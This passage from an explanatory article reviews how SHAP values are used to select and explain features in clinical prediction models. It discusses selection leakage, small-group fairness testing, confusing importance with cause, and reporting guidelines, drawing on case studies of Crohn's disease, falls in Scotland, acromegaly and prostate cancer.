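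The researchers repeated the audit on models that used only features chosen inside each training fold. The main model's AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.735, but the drop was not statistically significant in a corrected test. The gap between the sexes looked broadly similar, so feature selection neither caused nor removed the inequality in this study.

Ferrara warns that fixed thresholds are unreliable for small groups. Suppose a model approves half of the applicants in both a large group and a small one in the long run. In a sample of 20 people from the small group, the disparate-impact ratio falls below 0.8 by chance about 13% of the time, compared with about 0.2% in a sample of 200. Ferrara recommends hypothesis tests that adapt to the size of each group. This matters most for combinations such as older women from one ethnic minority, because each added characteristic shrinks the sample.

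The checks differ in which of the four problems they can detect:

| Check | Proxy | Feature that matters only to a small group | Biased outcomes | Misleading choice of model or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute interventional SHAP | No | No | No | No |
| SHAP division of the gap | Yes | Only if the feature shifts the group's average | No | Gives the true total, perhaps under the wrong features |
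| Inspector that guesses the group | Yes | Flags the feature as unequal treatment | No | No |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Yes, if group membership joins first | No | No | Resists tricks that rely on unrealistic cases |
| SHAP ranking for fairness | Often | May remove the feature | No | No |
| Decisions and errors by group | Shows the gap but not its source | Yes, if the data record the group | Only with a second measure of the outcome | Yes |

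No method that relies on the recorded outcome can detect bias in that outcome. In the hospital example, an audit that compares predicted with actual spending finds no errors in either group. To find the bias, the auditor has to compare how ill the two groups are at the same predicted cost. At a predicted cost of $5,000, patients in group A have two illnesses and patients in group B have four. That comparison needs both the group column and a measure of illness that doesn't depend on spending, so the hospital should keep both in its audit data even if selection removes them from the model.

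## What clinical prediction studies show

Medical researchers publish many models that predict an outcome for individual patients, and papers that use SHAP tend to follow similar steps:

1. Gather the records of past patients and list the candidate features.
2. Set aside 20% to 30% of the patients at random.
3. Shorten the list, for instance with significance tests or recursive elimination.
4. Train several kinds of model and pick the one with the highest AUROC.
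5. Compute SHAP values for that model and discuss the features at the top.

In this workflow, SHAP only explains the model, because another method has already chosen the features. Chen and Huang (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Disease-Free Survival in Breast Cancer*, compared five machine-learning methods on 861 patients and applied SHAP to the best model. That model's five-year AUROC was 0.840 on those patients, 0.822 on 370 others from the same centre and 0.762 on 304 from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection. Most of the drop appeared only in patients from elsewhere, which a random split can't reveal. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a study of heart patients, also used SHAP only for interpretation, and computed it on the external patients too, to check whether the model relied on the same features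 there.

Step 4 can let the test patients influence the result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-driven risk assessment of severe Mycoplasma pneumoniae in children*, trained 113 algorithms and algorithm combinations on 282 children, ranked them by AUROC on 120 test children and kept the top four. They then used recursive elimination within the training set to cut 32 features to 16. The final model's AUROC of 0.805 was measured on the same 120 children used to help select it, so it is probably somewhat too high.

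### Selection outside the validation

Two reviews also identify feature selection before data splitting as a leakage risk. *Biomarker-based machine learning for malignant transformation in oral potentially malignant disorders* covers models that predict which mouth lesions will become cancer. All three of its genomic studies chose their genes before cross-validation, and the reviewers judged the risk of leakage high. The systematic review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* lists feature selection before the train–test split as one of four recurring sources of leakage. Three genomic studies can't show how common the practice is across medicine, and both reviews address feature selection in general rather than attribution scores in particular.

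When researchers select features with SHAP, it matters which patients' data they use to compute the scores. In *A deep learning model for automated assessment of neonates at risk*, the researchers trained a neural network on newborns' behaviour and clinical data, then averaged absolute SHAP values over all the samples. They dropped the clinical features that scored 0.025 or less, refitted the network on the remaining 95 features and reported the refitted network's performance. If the samples included the test babies, the test data influenced which features were kept.

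*Integrated Machine Learning and Survival Analysis Modeling for Enhanced Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024) took the 40 features with the highest mean absolute SHAP from each of several classifiers, pooled them with the features of an established risk equation, and compared the resulting models by five-fold cross-validation. The comparison is sound only if the SHAP ranking is repeated inside each fold.

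### Importance read as cause

Zhong, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting diagnosis and survival of bone metastasis in breast cancer*, used the records of 283,373 US patients to predict whether breast cancer had spread to the bones. They selected features with significance tests and used SHAP only to explain the model, which had an AUROC of 0.98. Surgery ranked first in the SHAP analysis, and they had already called it "the most prominent protective factor" based on their logistic regression.

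In the training data, 94.6% of all patients had surgery, compared with 34.4% of those with bone metastases, probably because doctors operate less often once they know the cancer has spread. SHAP correctly ranked surgery as the feature the model relied on most, but surgery should be removed from a tool for finding undetected metastases, because the decision to operate depends on doctors having already looked for them.

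According to the pneumonia study's abstract, breathing difficulty, a raised inflammation marker and low T cells "synergistically drive severe illness risk". But the researchers' definition of severe illness includes low blood oxygen and visible effort to breathe, such as nasal flaring. Breathing difficulty is almost part of the outcome, so it would rank high whatever the biology. According to the kidney disease review, this kind of overlap is another way leakage can occur.

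Some papers are more careful. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP score for embryo quality isn't evidence that improving it would raise the chance of a birth. Individual papers like these can't show how often researchers mistake importance for cause.

### Crohn's disease: from 109 features to six

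Kang, Jang and colleagues (2021) used SHAP to select model inputs in *Development of a Clinical and Genetic Prediction Model for Early Intestinal Resection*. They wanted to predict which patients with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, would need part of the intestine removed within three years of diagnosis. Of 337 patients from 15 Korean hospitals, 46 had the operation. The team trained on 286 of these patients and kept 51 for internal validation. They used another 126 patients, from a separate hospital, for external validation.

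In one study, researchers tested 6.2 million genetic variants against the outcome in the training set and kept the 102 with a p-value below 0.000002. They then added seven clinical features. A boosted-tree model using all 109 features had an AUROC of 0.976 in five-fold cross-validation but only 0.552 on the internal validation set.

Kang and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting. Selection leakage probably contributed, because they chose the 102 variants using all 286 training patients before the cross-validation. The earlier noise example had 5,000 columns, while this study had more than 5 million. Even at that strict threshold, about 12 useless variants would pass each round of testing by chance.

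The team then removed the features with the lowest SHAP values, round after round. They allowed the AUROC to fall by no more than 0.05 from the first model's cross-validated 0.976, which puts the floor at 0.926. After 20 rounds, six features remained: age, disease behaviour (whether the bowel had narrowed or been penetrated) and four variants. Their cross-validated AUROC was 0.929, just above the floor. This fits a procedure guided by cross-validation on the training set, with the validation patients kept out of it. The 0.929 still carries the leak from the variant screening, so the scores on other patients are the ones to trust:

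| Model | Features | Internal AUROC (51 patients) | External AUROC (126 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease behaviour alone | 1 | 0.868 | 0.457 |
| Clinical features | 7 | 0.782 | 0.805 |
| Clinical features and variants | 109 | 0.552 | 0.737 |
| After SHAP selection | 6 | 0.878 | 0.835 |

The internal scores are imprecise because only eight of the 51 patients had the operation. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.72 to 1 for the score of 0.878 and 0.33 to 0.78 for the score of 0.552. Disease behaviour alone performed almost as well as the final model on these patients, but slightly worse than chance on the external ones.

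The external set is better evidence, although it contains only 19 operations. Selection raised its AUROC by about 0.10, but the gain over the seven clinical features was only 0.030. The paper reports p < 0.001 for this smaller difference, which is hard to reconcile with a standard error of about 0.06 for each AUROC. The team ran the elimination only on the model with variants, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the genes add.

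The final list is also partly redundant. Two of its four variants lie about 2,000 DNA letters apart and correlate at about 0.91. Their squared correlation of 0.83 was below the 0.85 cutoff the team used to filter out correlated pairs, and SHAP elimination then kept both. The team did not try another selection method on the same 109 features, so the improvement may come more from having a short list than from SHAP.

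### Falls in Scotland: 409 candidates

Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models*, used SHAP to guide selection on a far larger dataset, the linked family-doctor and hospital records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Lothian. Of these people, 8,489 had a fall or related injury within a year.

The final model is a Cox model (a regression for the time until an event), which doctors can read and check. The team first trained a random survival forest, a random forest adapted to the same kind of outcome, and computed its SHAP values. They used these values to decide which features the Cox model should leave out, which needed curved effects and which should interact.

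The C-index measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that, of two people, the one who falls first has the higher predicted risk, so it reads like an AUROC. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are the right size. It should be 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme. On the 20% of patients held out for testing, the results were:

| Candidate features | Cox model | Parameters | C-index | Calibration slope |
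|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | All candidates | 73 | 0.715 | 0.961 |
| 59 | After SHAP recommendations | 70 | 0.719 | 0.962 |
| 409 | All candidates | 423 | 0.713 | 0.846 |
| 409 | After SHAP recommendations | 129 | 0.722 | 0.952 |

The team used SHAP to drop 304 of 409 candidates, and the larger benefit was better calibration. The training set had about 16 falls for each of the full model's 423 parameters, which was evidently too few, and cutting the model to 129 parameters corrected most of the miscalibration. Expanding the candidates from 59 to 409 raised the SHAP-guided model's C-index by only 0.003.

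These figures combine feature removal with the new curved effects and interactions. The team's earlier preprint, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, measures these changes separately, on a slightly different cohort and outcome. Removing 22 of 58 features barely changed the C-index (−0.001, 95% interval −0.002 to 0.000), while adding interactions alone raised it by 0.006. Advice about interactions seems to depend on the study design, though, since the preprint recommended 221 of them and the published analysis of 59 candidates has four.

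The preprint's rule excludes a feature if the upper end of the 95% interval for its mean absolute SHAP value is no more than 5% of the standard deviation of mean absolute SHAP values across all features. One dominant feature, such as age, increases that standard deviation, which makes the other features easier to exclude.

The team applied the rule separately to patients with typical low risk and patients with typical high risk, to avoid losing features that matter only for some people. Anti-inflammatory painkillers, for instance, mattered mainly in the low-risk group. The rule would still have dropped visual impairment, probably because few patients had it on record, and the researchers leave such decisions to clinicians.

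All patients in the preprint's main analysis come from one region, so the analysis has no external validation. The tests on public datasets are too small to make up for this. In one, with 1,151 HIV patients, the C-index rose from 0.725 to 0.770, but the test set would contain only about 24 events. The calibration slope moved from 1.156 to 1.650, further from the ideal value of 1, although the preprint describes calibration as similar.

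### Acromegaly: three features from 49 scans

In small studies, a short list of selected features can be fragile, whatever method chooses it. In *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly*, Ruiz, Mateu-Estivill and colleagues (2026) tried to predict who would respond to a drug for acromegaly, a disease in which a pituitary tumour usually produces too much growth hormone. Of their 49 patients, 26 responded. The features were radiomic, meaning numbers that software calculates from a scan, such as measures of the tumour's texture. The researchers used SHAP only to explain the models, not to choose the features.

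The team selected features inside each training fold of a repeated cross-validation. They ranked the features by how well each one alone separated responders from the rest, removed near-duplicates and kept the top three. Logistic regression on these features had an AUROC of 0.729 and classified 33 patients correctly.

The researchers then looked at which features had come up most often across the folds, picked three by hand and ran the cross-validation again with those three fixed. The AUROC rose to 0.798, with 39 patients classified correctly. But they had chosen the three features using data from every patient, so this is selection leakage again. The paper presents the result as exploratory in its discussion but as the main finding in its abstract.

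The team also measured how much their result was inflated by trying 11 kinds of model and reporting the best. The inflation was about 0.01, far less than the 0.069 gap between the hand-picked features and the automatic ones.

Next, they repeated the development of the automatic three-feature model on 1,000 bootstrap samples. Its features came back much less often than the cross-validation had suggested:

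| Texture feature | Share of cross-validation folds | Share of bootstrap samples |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster shade, coarse scale | 98% | 50.5% |
| Cluster shade, finer scale | 64% | 27.0% |
| Run entropy | 58% | 15.5% |

There are two likely reasons for the difference. The cross-validation shares for the five most common features add up to more than three per fold, so they must come from longer lists, where a feature is more likely to appear. Cross-validation also changes the data less, since each training fold has about 39 of the 49 patients, while a bootstrap sample has about 31 different ones.

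Classifications of individual patients were also unstable. On average, 26% of the bootstrap models classified a given patient differently from the original model, and for six of the 49 patients, most of the bootstrap models did. SHAP, permutation importance and the model's coefficients all ranked coarse cluster shade first, but because they all described the same fitted model, their agreement is no evidence that another sample of patients would have produced the same list of features.

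### Prostate cancer: one feature in every resample

In *Predictors of guideline-concordant treatment intensification in metastatic castration-sensitive prostate cancer*, Odro, Bychinski and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 42 men with advanced prostate cancer would get the intensified treatment that guidelines recommend, and 32 did. They selected features by recursive elimination with a random forest inside nested cross-validation, and used SHAP only to explain the final model.

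The elimination kept insurance coverage for the newer hormone drugs in all 100 resamples. It kept the share of biopsy samples that contained cancer in 71% of them, state of residence in 46% and smoking history in 45%. When the team ran the elimination on all 42 men, the final three variables included smoking history but not state of residence, although their selection rates were almost identical.

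Judging by the baseline figures, only insurance coverage appears to have carried much information. Of the men who got intensified treatment, 31 of 32 had it, compared with 4 of 10 among the rest. The biopsy share averaged 0.66 in one group and 0.64 in the other. It may have been selected so often because random forests favor features with many distinct values.

Predicting intensified treatment for every man with coverage would have been right for 37 of the 42. The random forest was right for 35 according to the results table and 36 according to the abstract, which also give different AUROCs for it, 0.722 and 0.650 respectively. The one-feature rule has an advantage because it was derived from the same patients it was tested on, but the comparison gives little reason to think the other features help.

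Even the meaning of the top feature is uncertain. The baseline table lists 28 men as insured but 35 as having insurance coverage for the drugs. The second column may record whether someone approved the drug for that patient, which would put it very close to the outcome. As in the hospital-spending example, the outcome is the care people received, so a model will learn who had access to it.

### Comparing the four cases

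| Study | Patients with the rarer outcome | Role of SHAP | Validation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 46 of 337, plus 19 of 126 external | Selected the features | Random split and a separate hospital | 0.835 external |
| Yan and colleagues | 8,489 of 220,341 | Guided the selection | Random split | 0.722 |
| Ruiz and colleagues | 23 of 49 | Explained the model | Repeated cross-validation | 0.729 with automatic selection |
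| Odro and colleagues | 10 of 42 | Explained the model | Nested cross-validation | 0.650 or 0.722 |

The Crohn's study has outside patients but few operations, while the falls study has thousands of events but no outside patients. The other two studies are too small to show which features matter. They also didn't use SHAP to choose features, so they are evidence about short feature lists from small samples, not about SHAP.

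The firmest result comes from the falls study, which shows that a SHAP ranking can help remove many features from a large dataset without losing accuracy. In the Crohn's study, a six-feature model beat a 109-feature one on new patients, though with a wide margin of error. Neither study shows that SHAP selects features better than a penalised regression would. The falls team fit a penalised Cox model for comparison, but it included every pairwise interaction, so the comparison tested the whole design and not feature selection alone. The four studies also can't represent the field, because teams that recruit a second hospital or publish their instability figures are probably more careful than most.

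### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask

TRIPOD+AI, one of two sets of guidelines that apply to all these papers, is a 2024 checklist of what a paper on a prediction model should report. The items include how the researchers chose their initial predictors, whether they narrowed the list before building the model, and what steps they took to build and internally validate it. Using a SHAP ranking to decide which features to keep is one of those steps.

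PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging how far to trust a study, has 16 questions about developing the model and 18 about evaluating it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a systematic review that applies it. The questions cover participants and data, predictors, outcome and analysis, and an answer of "no" or "probably no" flags a concern. The original PROBAST, from 2019, included questions on whether researchers had avoided choosing predictors by testing each one separately against the outcome, and whether they had allowed for overfitting. The Crohn's, bone metastasis and acromegaly studies all screened features one at a time, though the acromegaly team did so inside the training folds.

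In 2021, Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues applied the original PROBAST, a tool for assessing risk of bias, to 152 studies of machine-learning prediction models. They rated 148 of 171 analyses at high risk of bias, most often because of problems in the statistical analysis.

Complete reporting lets readers find a method's weak points, though it doesn't guarantee that the method is sound. Kang and colleagues published before TRIPOD+AI existed, but they state which patients they used to screen the variants, which is enough to identify the leak. Ruiz and colleagues completed the TRIPOD+AI checklist, and their paper gives enough detail to show that 0.798 is too optimistic. A doctor who reads only their abstract, however, will see 0.798 but not 0.729.
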